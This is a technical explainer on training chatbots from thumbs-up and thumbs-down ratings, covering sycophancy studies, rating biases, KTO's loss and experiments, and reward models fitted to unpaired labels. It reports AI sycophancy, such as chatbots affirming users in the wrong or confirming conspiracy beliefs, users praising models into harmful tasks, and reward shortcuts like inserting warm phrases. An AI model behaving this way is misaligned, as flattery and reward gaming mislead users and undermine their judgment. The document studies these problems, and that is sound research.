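People's liking for agreement is a shared error, and experiments have measured it well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns, without knowing that the researchers had made it either sycophantic or critical.

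In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot raised their belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

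A more varied group of raters would not remove this bias. Cheng and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured, including demographics and personality, significantly changed the preference for sycophantic replies. Participants rated replies lower when told they came from an AI rather than a human, but the replies influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. Some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

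The experiments compared affirming replies only with disapproving ones, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because they found that people often took them as agreement. This matters little to a developer who trains on ratings, since affirming users still gets higher ratings than telling them they are wrong. However, participants gave their ratings on a scale, and a half-point difference might not change many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

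Actual thumbs show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. For example, Claude might confirm that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, declare a partner "toxic", or write all of a user's romantic messages. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these outcomes got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

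The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't only a result of people rating personal topics more generously than technical ones. But the same users might have liked a more careful response just as much, which the data can't show. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so it's hard to know what in a conversation led to the thumb. Cheng and colleagues used random assignment to show that affirmation itself raises ratings, which partly addresses these problems.

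A reward model doesn't have to fully reflect users' preference for disempowering responses. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 artificial prompts chosen to draw out such responses. They sampled up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering responses much. Signals other than raw thumbs had apparently offset users' liking for these responses, but the reward model still did not reliably avoid them.

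### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Users usually rate a response while it is still on the screen, so their ratings don't reflect problems that appear later. A tenant who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's review of a lease might want to withdraw it a year later, when the landlord keeps the deposit.

In some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users saw the consequences of following a response before the conversation ended. They sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly". Conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. The share of thumbs-up was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users went on believing what they had been told.

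This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the classifier relied on what users wrote. It often identified regretted actions from users' expressions of regret, and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who express regret will be less inclined to press thumbs-up than users who say their eyes have been opened. Even so, the contrast shows why the timing matters, since users can correct a rating for a bad outcome only if they notice the outcome and connect it with the response.

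One remedy is to show raters the possible outcomes of a response before they rate it. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by having language models act as consultants and showing raters simulated outcomes of their advice. Across three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on these hindsight ratings served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high. This suggests that the problem arises partly because raters lack information, rather than because they prefer bad advice.

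The method works only as well as the simulation. If a simulator wrongly predicts that the landlord will return the deposit, the rater will approve of the bad advice with even more confidence. *RLHS* acknowledges that simple simulations may be inadequate when consequences unfold in stages over a long time. For an everyday chatbot, a developer could instead ask users to rate a response some weeks later, but few users rate responses even immediately, and other events would also have affected the outcome by then.

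### Deliberate misrating

Some users praise a response because they want something from the model. In the LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues found users encouraging a model with praise while trying to get it to perform harmful tasks. In samples of 1,000 prompts from both LMSYS and WildChat, they also found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users tended to praise the model when it answered an improper request instead of refusing.

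This evidence applies only partly to thumbs. Users have less reason to give a thumb as a tactic because, unlike written praise, it doesn't become part of the conversation or influence the model's next response. But a user who wanted a forbidden answer may sincerely press thumbs-up after getting it. That thumb accurately reflects how useful the response was to the user, but the developer also counts harm to other people as part of quality. People can also submit false ratings to damage a model, which is a form of data poisoning.

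### What thumbs have in their favour

Despite these faults, thumbs cost little to collect, and a popular chatbot receives them in large numbers. They come from users asking questions they really have. A paid annotator can judge whether a bug fix looks sensible, but the user knows whether the program now works. Only the user can report that an accurate explanation was too difficult for them.

The main cheap alternative to thumbs is to have another language model rate the responses, but language models also miss some problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two language models revise the responses, with and without seeing the complaint. A separate language model then checked whether each revision had solved the problem. The larger model solved 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller one solved 26% without it and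 53% with it.

They then looked at the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem. The judge preferred that revision to the other one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that language models have trouble recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When they tested the larger model as a judge on artificially damaged answers, it chose correctly 88% of the time if it could repair the damage unaided and 72% if it needed feedback. A user's complaint can therefore add information that an automated judge lacks.

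The results from real conversations are uncertain because the model that judged whether a problem had been solved often disagreed with a human annotator. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the artificially damaged answers, agreement was 0.81. Complaints helped there too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

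Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, either using the complaint or starting from scratch. A reward model scored the answer based on the complaint higher just 19% of the time when given only the original prompt, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback doesn't reliably produce better answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such comparisons are biased against feedback, and the rise from 19% to 48% does show how much the result depends on giving the reward model information about what the user wanted.

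Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint usually explains what was wrong. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the good-or-bad label from each follow-up message and training on the labels with KTO. One small model, Mistral-7B, improved on both of their benchmarks, whether the labels came from LMSYS or WildChat. Another, Vicuna-7B, barely changed on the easier benchmark and got worse on the harder one. Some of the noise came from mislabeled messages, since the language model that sorted them into praise, complaint or neither was right only about 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. Thumbs avoid this source of error because users choose the labels themselves.

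## KTO: training directly on unpaired thumbs

KTO learns from single thumbs by measuring each response against a baseline, the reference point z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this idea from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point rather than by its absolute size.

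### From gambles to responses

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 80% and costs $100 otherwise. It is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which gives the subjective value of an outcome z:

v(z) = (z − z0)^α for gains, and −λ · (z0 − z)^α for losses

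If α is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first. If λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Kahneman and Tversky's estimates for a typical person in 1992 were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values and a reference point of zero, the gamble is worth about as much as $30 in cash. (People also misjudge probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

In KTO, the outcome is the implied reward, r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], instead of a sum of money. KTO trains the policy to move the implied rewards of thumbs-up responses above the reference point and those of thumbs-down responses below it. Implied rewards can be large because they add up over all the tokens in a response. At r = 10, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response, but if the response has 200 tokens, each token is only about 5% more likely on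 average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the exponent in the original value function made training numerically unstable. The function's slope is infinite at the reference point, and the curve hardly flattens far from it. With α = 0.88, the slope for gains is 0.67 at a distance of 10 and still 0.51 at a distance of 100. They replaced the function with the logistic curve σ, which also flattens in both directions but has a finite slope everywhere and levels off completely.

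The psychology behind this is only an analogy. Users see a response but not its probability under two models, and nobody has measured whether they value log-probabilities as they value dollars. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to generated text. The case for KTO therefore depends on how well it trains models.

### The loss, and the settings a developer chooses

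Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all labelled responses:

thumbs-up: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z0))]

thumbs-down: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z0 − r))]

The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable. Suppose β = 0.1, z0 = 2 and both weights are 1. A response with r = 10 has σ(0.8) = 0.69, so its loss is 0.31 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0.69 if the user pressed thumbs-down. Each response's loss lies between zero and its weight, so no single rating can dominate the total.

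β sets how soon the curve flattens. At β = 0.1, a response 20 nats above the reference point reaches 88% of the maximum value, and training still gains by raising it further. At β = 0.5, a response reaches 95% after only 6 nats. A larger β therefore tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in the two-stage recipe. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default, smaller values if the model has already trained on the same data, and values up to 0.5 if the reference model is very good.

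The weights λ_D and λ_U replace prospect theory's λ, which applies to every outcome below the reference point. In KTO, the weight instead depends on which thumb the user pressed, so a response with a thumbs-up has weight λ_D even when its implied reward is below z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention this mismatch and suggest that a better design might vary the weight during training.

In practice, developers use the weights to correct for unequal numbers of thumbs. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the rule is

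(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) should lie between 1 and 1.5

With 8,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, a developer who leaves λ_D at 1 would set λ_U between about 2.7 and 4. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this range by experiment. The best ratio of total thumbs-up weight to total thumbs-down weight varied with the data, from 4:3 on three datasets of human feedback to 1:1 on UltraFeedback. They suggest giving thumbs-down more weight where avoiding bad responses matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

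The rule can correct for users who complain more readily than they praise, but only on average. If people press thumbs-down on bad code far more often than on bad advice, a single pair of weights cannot correct for both. Poorly chosen weights can also hurt performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved λ_D on balanced data, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

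### Estimating the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues define z0 as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for a given prompt. Computing it properly would require sampling many responses from the policy for every prompt at every training step. That is too slow, so KTO estimates it from responses already in the batch, the small group of examples the model processes together.

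To estimate z0, KTO pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt. Suppose a batch contains an egg question, a tax question, a request for a poem and a database question. KTO computes how much training has changed the log-probability of the tax answer as a reply to the egg question, of the poem as a reply to the tax question, and so on. If these four changes, or log-ratios, are −3, 1, 4 and 2, their average is 1, and every example in the batch uses z0 = 1. If the average is negative, KTO sets z0 to zero, since a true KL divergence is never negative.

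Using matched pairs instead of mismatched ones would also give a misleading estimate of the reference point. Researchers often choose the responses in a dataset because they are especially good or bad, so their implied rewards are more extreme than those of the policy's ordinary output. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but add that people's own reference points are biased too, because people give too much weight to the responses they rated most recently.

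Small batches make the estimate worse. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, part of the documentation for TRL, a widely used library of training code, recommends at least four examples per step and warns that combining many smaller batches before each update does not fix the problem. The estimate is unnecessary if the reference model has already learned to imitate the responses now used as desirable examples. The divergence then stays near zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z0 = 0.

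KTO also treats z0 as a constant when it computes each update. Although z0 depends on the policy's parameters, KTO does not backpropagate through it.

### How strongly each thumb pulls

These choices make the effect of a thumb easy to derive. Let s = σ(β(r − z0)). The slope of the logistic curve at any point is s(1 − s), and the chain rule multiplies it by β. Since z0 counts as fixed and the reference model is frozen, only log π(y | x) changes with the policy's parameters. The gradient of the loss is therefore

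thumbs-up: −λ_D · β · s(1 − s) · ∇ log π(y | x)

thumbs-down: +λ_U · β · s(1 − s) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Training moves against the gradient, so a thumbs-up makes the response more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. The factor s(1 − s) sets how strongly. It peaks at 0.25 when r equals z0 and shrinks toward zero as r moves away from z0 in either direction. The table gives its value for a response with a thumbs-up when β = 0.1 and z0 = 2. The last column shows 1 − s, the factor that results from replacing σ in the loss with log σ, the function that DPO uses.

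| Implied reward r | KTO's factor, s(1 − s) | Factor with log σ, 1 − s |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Both versions nearly stop pulling on a praised response once it has become much more likely. If training has instead made a praised response much less likely, log σ pulls on it hardest, because it is among the policy's worst mistakes according to the labels. KTO pulls on such responses very weakly, with a response at −40 getting only about one fourteenth the pull of a response at 10.

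Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the reference point's role by saying that if the model raises the reward of a good response in a blunt way, the KL term rises too and the model makes no progress. For example, if training makes every cheerful response more likely, whether or not it answers the question, r and z0 may rise together and leave the value of the praised response unchanged. This can remove the benefit of a blunt change, but nothing in the gradient opposes the change. Because z0 is fixed within each update, it affects the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. KTO therefore lacks the explicit penalty for drift that the two-stage recipe imposes.

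### The reference point as an average

The average implied reward of the policy's own responses to a prompt is, by definition, the KL divergence for that prompt. If z0 is the exact divergence, then

r(x, y) − z0(x) = r(x, y) − average of r(x, y′) over responses y′ drawn from the policy

This has the form of an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), for a task that ends after a single action. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the implied reward is the reward. In the earlier example with two egg answers, subtracting the divergence of 0.37 nats from the implied rewards of 0.59 and −1.61 nats gives advantages of 0.22 and −1.98. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities of 90% and 10%, is zero, as it must be for advantages.

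The reward in this identity comes from the model's probabilities and need not match what users want. But if the policy is the best one for some true reward under the two-stage recipe, that reward equals β times the implied reward plus β · log Z(x), where β here is the weight on the penalty for drift. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves β(r − z0), the true advantage. During training, before the policy reaches such an optimum, r − z0 describes how far the policy has already moved toward or away from a response, compared with its typical output.

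KTO uses this advantage only to set how strongly training pulls on a response. The pull is strongest when the advantage is exactly zero and weakens as the advantage moves away from zero in either direction. The thumb alone decides whether the response becomes more or less likely, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a response with a negative advantage becomes less likely. COACH, by contrast, takes the trainer's feedback itself as the advantage.

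The identity holds even less closely with the practical estimate. KTO uses one number for the whole batch, although the divergence may be much larger for an essay than for a one-line answer. The estimate also comes from responses that were written for other prompts, possibly not by the current policy, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose the true divergence for an essay prompt is 12 nats while the batch estimate is 1. A typical essay with r = 12 should have an advantage of zero and a factor of 0.25, but KTO places it 11 nats above the reference point and gives it a factor of 0.19.

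An error of that size does little harm, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around its middle when β is small. Larger errors can nearly stop learning. Suppose training has gone badly and praised responses have fallen to r = −30 and criticized ones to −50, while z0 is held at zero. The factors are then 0.045 and 0.007. With a reference point of −40, halfway between the two groups, both would be 0.20.

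Binary classifier optimization (BCO), another method for unpaired labels, allows such a reference point, computed by averaging the implied rewards of good and bad examples in the batch. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses this approach to train on individual users' ratings and argues that it reduces the bias in KTO's estimate and keeps the gradients informative for every example.

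### What the experiments of 2024 found

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO in 2024 on Pythia and Llama models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the good responses in the dataset. When the models had first trained on examples of good answers, KTO and DPO did about equally well. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for the smallest and largest. There was no significant difference for the Pythia models.

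The Llama models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. KTO kept responses at about their original length, and the two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with both steps. Part of KTO's advantage in this comparison may therefore come from avoiding these problems with DPO rather than from learning more about what people like.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr that had already been trained on example answers. They trained it on UltraFeedback for one pass through the data, then tested it on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also changed one part of KTO at a time.

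| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None after the example answers | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO in mathematics is the most striking result, since neither method had a mathematics checker to learn from. But on TyDi QA, a test with questions in several languages, KTO scored 31.2, below both DPO (36.5) and the starting model (36.3).

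Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. A score near 50 would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Sampling error of that size could explain the whole effect of setting z0 to zero, but not easily the gap between KTO and DPO.

The straight-line version, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call risk-neutral, collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard but still scored slightly above DPO on GSM8K. A straight line has the same slope however far a response's probability has moved, so the loss for a thumbs-down can keep falling without limit as the response becomes less likely. This probably damaged the model's other abilities. Flattening the curve therefore seems to matter more than the exact reference point.

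### Labels made from preference pairs

These experiments tested unpaired training, but the labels were not real thumbs. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly took preference pairs and labelled the preferred response "good" and the other "bad", which they call a naive assumption. If both responses to the egg question were excellent, one would still get the equivalent of a thumbs-down. In UltraFeedback, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people. TRL now does the same conversion automatically when developers supply pairs.

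KTO might have benefited from seeing both halves of each pair, so the researchers tried to remove that advantage by discarding up to 90% of the good responses before training Llama-7B. This left as few as one good response for every ten bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still beat DPO trained on the complete data, which suggests that a developer with few thumbs-up could still use KTO.

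They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers, keeping only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers over the dataset's good responses 63.1% of the time. The figure was 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. KTO still worked well with less data, but its lead over DPO in the single-response test is within the margin of error.

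In a separate test, paid workers compared 214 responses from each model with the dataset's good responses. They preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a significant difference that GPT-4 had not found. The workers skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, so the result mostly reflects how appropriate the responses seemed to a general reader.

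Even with one response per prompt, each label recorded how that response had compared with another. A real user who presses a thumb may have seen no alternative. Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results with KTO on labels from users' follow-up messages, which are noisy but closer to that situation.

Some services collect only positive signals, such as Meta's hearts. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with KTO on good responses alone, and it scored about as well as a model trained to imitate those responses. The average score over six tests was 31.1 with β = 0.1 and 29.6 with β = 0.01, compared with 29.7 for imitation. With only hearts to train on, KTO would therefore have little advantage over imitation.

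### Wrong labels and disagreement

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its r − z0 goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of log π(y | x) stays bounded. This follows from the factor s(1 − s). They suggest that the shrinking gradient helps KTO ignore noise, because a praised response with a very low implied reward may have a wrong label. They have revised their theorems and proofs since the first version of the paper in February 2024, and this result is from the current version.

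At the start of training, however, the policy equals the reference model, so r = 0 for every response and z0 = 0. Every label, right or wrong, gets the full factor of 0.25. KTO can discount a wrong label only after other labels have moved the policy the opposite way. If 90 users correctly reject a dangerous instruction and 10 approve it by accident, the 90 rejections lower its probability until the 10 approvals have little effect.

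The same process also discounts correct labels when most people share an error. Suppose most tenants approve of a chatbot's groundless reassurance about their leases, and training raises such a response to r = 40. A tenant who has found the bad clause then presses thumbs-down. This is the only informed label, but because it disagrees with what the policy has already learned, KTO gives it a factor of 0.021 with the settings used above, less than a tenth of the maximum.

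Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit when good behaviour follows a complicated pattern. A rare but correct answer to a difficult medical question could look just like a mislabelled one. They suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data, which would keep the influence of these examples stronger for longer but would also strengthen the influence of wrong labels.

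Another theorem concerns disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The best policy under DPO satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

With β = 0.1, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model gave B 100 times the probability of A, the best DPO policy would still produce B, the minority's answer, about 63% of the time. The reference probabilities of long responses can easily differ by more than a factor of 58, which is only about 4 nats.

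KTO turns each of those comparisons into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser. Of every 100 thumbs on answer A, 60 are up and 40 are down, while answer B gets 40 up and 60 down. If λ_D and λ_U are equal, each update therefore makes A more likely relative to B, regardless of which answer was more likely under the reference model. The proof also shows that when there are only two possible answers, the best KTO policy always gives the majority's answer.

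Whether this is an improvement depends on why the raters disagree. If 40% of them simply made mistakes, the policy should give answer A every time. If people have different tastes in pasta, a policy that serves only the majority neglects everyone else. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that widespread use of such models could make people's preferences more alike. DPO's result for the same split isn't simply a mistake either, since DPO is partly meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. The theorem also assumes equal weights, but the rule for unbalanced data usually makes them unequal.

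Their remaining theorem concerns adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. This leaves preferences between those responses unchanged, but they prove that it changes the values KTO's logistic function assigns to them if the reference point stays fixed. Fitting preferences well therefore does not necessarily maximize the value people get. They suggest this may be one reason human judges favoured KTO more than GPT-4 did. But the result depends on keeping the reference point fixed, because a reference point equal to the exact average of the rewards would rise by the same amount and cancel the change.

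### Stability and later variants

Later researchers have found KTO less reliable than the 2024 results suggest. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) trained models to avoid harmful content in Singlish, an informal variety of English spoken in Singapore. KTO made the model safer, but partway through training the KL divergence jumped and the rewards on unsafe examples fell. Training on example answers before KTO removed the jump, and a modified loss, KTO-S, also made training more stable. For a model that has not yet learned the task, it is therefore worth training on example answers first, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found this step unnecessary for large Llama models.

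The flattening of the curve may also cause trouble. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports that KTO's performance degraded in experiments, and suggests that early updates can make good responses from later in the dataset less likely. By the time training reaches those responses, their implied rewards are so low that KTO's gradient on them is very small, whereas losses based on log σ would still give a large one. This explanation fits the mathematics, but in the 2024 experiments, switching KTO to log σ lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points. Which curve is better probably depends on whether most low-reward examples are mislabelled or are good responses that earlier updates made less likely.

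Advice on the learning rate also varies. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, several times what DPO usually needs, while Hugging Face recommends no more than 10⁻⁶ for most models at the default β. If the rate is too high, praised and criticized responses both become less likely, and a reference point of zero works worst in that situation.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, extended KTO to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many hidden words at once over several rounds. The exact probability of such a model's response takes too long to compute, so the usual implied reward isn't available. Jindal and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound on the response's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and use the difference between the two estimates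 as the implied reward.

They also replace the mismatched pairs with the average implied reward of the examples in the batch. This needs no extra computation, and they prove that no other constant baseline gives their estimates less variance from random sampling. The proof doesn't show that the batch average is closer to the true KL divergence. An automatic judge preferred the trained version of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to the original, with an adjusted win rate of 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Unpaired training therefore works for such models, but these comparisons don't test whether it beats training on pairs. Discarding good examples hurt more than discarding bad ones.

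Other variants label parts of a response. *Step-KTO* (2025) labels each step of a mathematical solution as well as the final answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) does something similar for the functions in a program, using the results of running them. A single thumbs-down on a long program does not show which function was wrong, so KTO makes every part of the response less likely. Finer labels avoid this, but they come from automatic checks that do not exist for most user requests.

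KTO usually works offline, on responses collected before training begins. In online methods, the current policy writes new responses, which are labeled during training. Repeating KTO in rounds with fresh ratings, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, falls between the two. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh compared offline and online versions of KTO, DPO and GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same prompts and the same reward model to judge the responses. When training started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, the online versions won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions against a leading model's answers.

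They then closed this gap without collecting new responses. At every training step, they replaced the reference model with the policy's previous version, and they counted changes in any single word's probability only up to a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but the limit was necessary to match online training. With the updated reference model, the implied reward r measures only the change since the last copy, rather than the total change since training began, so it no longer anchors the policy to the original model.

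The remedy did not work on all data. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh got significantly worse results when they trained on the quarter of responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability. Thumbs on a chatbot's own recent responses would probably avoid this problem, because the model being trained could easily have generated those responses. The problem might remain with thumbs on responses from another company's model or a much older one.

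## Fitting a reward model to thumbs, and how its target differs from KTO's

The other way to train on thumbs keeps the two-stage process, with a reward model that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up. It can use the same data as KTO, but the two methods treat disagreement among raters differently.

### Predicting the thumb

As with preference pairs, the reward model gives each response a single number. Call this score f(x, y), to keep it apart from the implied reward r. The predicted probability of a thumbs-up is σ(f), and training minimizes the log loss, or cross-entropy:

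thumbs-up: −log σ(f)

thumbs-down: −log (1 − σ(f))

If the model predicts a 99% chance of thumbs-up, the loss is 0.01 when the user presses thumbs-up and 4.6 when the user presses thumbs-down, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used this loss to fit reward models to raters' good-or-bad judgments of summaries.

The score f is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. Suppose 80 of 100 raters approve of a response. In training, each thumbs-up pulls f up with strength 1 − p, and each thumbs-down pulls it down with strength p. The pulls balance at p = 0.8, because 80 × 0.2 equals 20 × 0.8. With enough data, the model therefore predicts the share of raters who approve.

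As Tang and colleagues explain, fitting a reward model to preference pairs is also a kind of binary classification, in which the log-odds are the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves that difference unchanged. With thumbs, the log-odds are the score of a single response, so the same change would make the model predict a thumbs-up for almost every response. Thumbs therefore determine the absolute level of the scores, which pairs cannot.

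### Probability or log-odds as the reward

The developer can use either σ(f) or f as the reward in the second stage. Both rank responses in the same order, but they give different rewards for the same improvement in approval. Raising approval from 50% to 59% adds 0.09 to the probability σ(f), and so does raising it from 90% to 99%. The first improvement adds 0.36 to the log-odds f, and the second adds 2.40.

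The formula for the best policy magnifies this difference. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1. If the reward is the probability of approval, a lead of 0.09 makes the better response about 2.5 times as likely as the other. If the reward is the log-odds, a response with 59% approval becomes 38 times as likely as one with 50%, and one with 99% becomes 26 billion times as likely as one with 90%. A value of β that suits one scale can therefore be badly wrong for the other. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by pushing predicted approval from 99% to 99.9%, where the classifier has few thumbs-down to learn from.

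### When positive labels are rare

Only 0.1% of messages get a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% of the training data. This increased the odds of a heart from 1/999 to 1/9, a factor of 111. If the extra hearts are a random sample of all hearts, then by Bayes' rule the odds for every response increase by the same factor, which adds the natural log of 111, about 4.7, to every log-odds score.

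| Actual chance of a heart | Chance predicted after upsampling | Actual log-odds | Log-odds after upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | −6.9 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 53% | −4.6 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 93% | −2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 97% | −1.4 | 3.3 |

The ranking of responses stays the same. If the log-odds are the reward, the optimal policy doesn't change either, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on it.

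If the probability is used as the reward, upsampling changes which improvements raise the reward most. Before upsampling, going from 10% to 20% raises it 11 times as much as going from 0.1% to 1%. After upsampling, the first improvement raises it only about a tenth as much as the second. A developer can undo this change by subtracting 4.7 from f before converting it to a probability. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt doesn't require the correction, because upsampling doesn't change their order.

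### Topics and users as shortcuts

A classifier trained on thumbs or hearts also learns how often different topics receive them and how often different users give them. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in areas such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. A classifier could therefore predict many hearts from the topic and the position in the conversation, without using the quality of the response.

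Suppose half of all messages are farewells and half are tax answers, and that 0.3% of the farewells and 0.05% of the tax answers get hearts. A classifier that recognizes only the topic would score a random message with a heart above a random message without one 68% of the time, counting ties as half. It would do no better than chance at ranking two answers to the same tax question. Testing a reward model on messages from different conversations can therefore overstate how useful it is for training.

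In theory, the topic's effect is harmless because it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. But the classifier scores the prompt and response together, so it may give higher scores to wording that is common in responses on popular topics. If farewells contain many warm phrases, for example, those phrases may raise the score of any response that includes them. The policy can't change a prompt's topic, but it could then raise its score by adding "take care" to an answer about taxes.

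Differences between users can create a similar shortcut. Han and colleagues' classifier took up to ten turns of conversation history as input, which may show that a user is unusually cheerful and generous with hearts. If the chatbot tends to match such users' tone, a cheerful tone in the response also predicts a heart, even if the tone had no effect on the user's decision to give one.

Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on unpaired labels. They took a public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the annotator had chosen it. A classifier trained on these labels ranked held-out pairs about 3% less accurately than a standard model trained on complete pairs. The gap narrowed as the data grew and was small beyond 100,000 examples. They attribute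 the gap to credit assignment, since a single label does not show whether the response, the user's prompt or an earlier turn was responsible.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers chose at random which response to keep, so every prompt was equally likely to get a good or a bad label. The classifier therefore could not use the topic or user as a shortcut. With real thumbs it can, and the loss of accuracy may be larger.

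### What each loss aims at when raters disagree

If 60% of raters approve of a response, log loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%, which is a log-odds score of 0.41. KTO's loss has no such stopping point. Write m for the response's margin over the reference point, β(r − z0). With equal weights and z0 fixed, KTO's average loss for this response is

0.6 · [1 − σ(m)] + 0.4 · [1 − σ(−m)] = 0.6 − 0.2 · σ(m)

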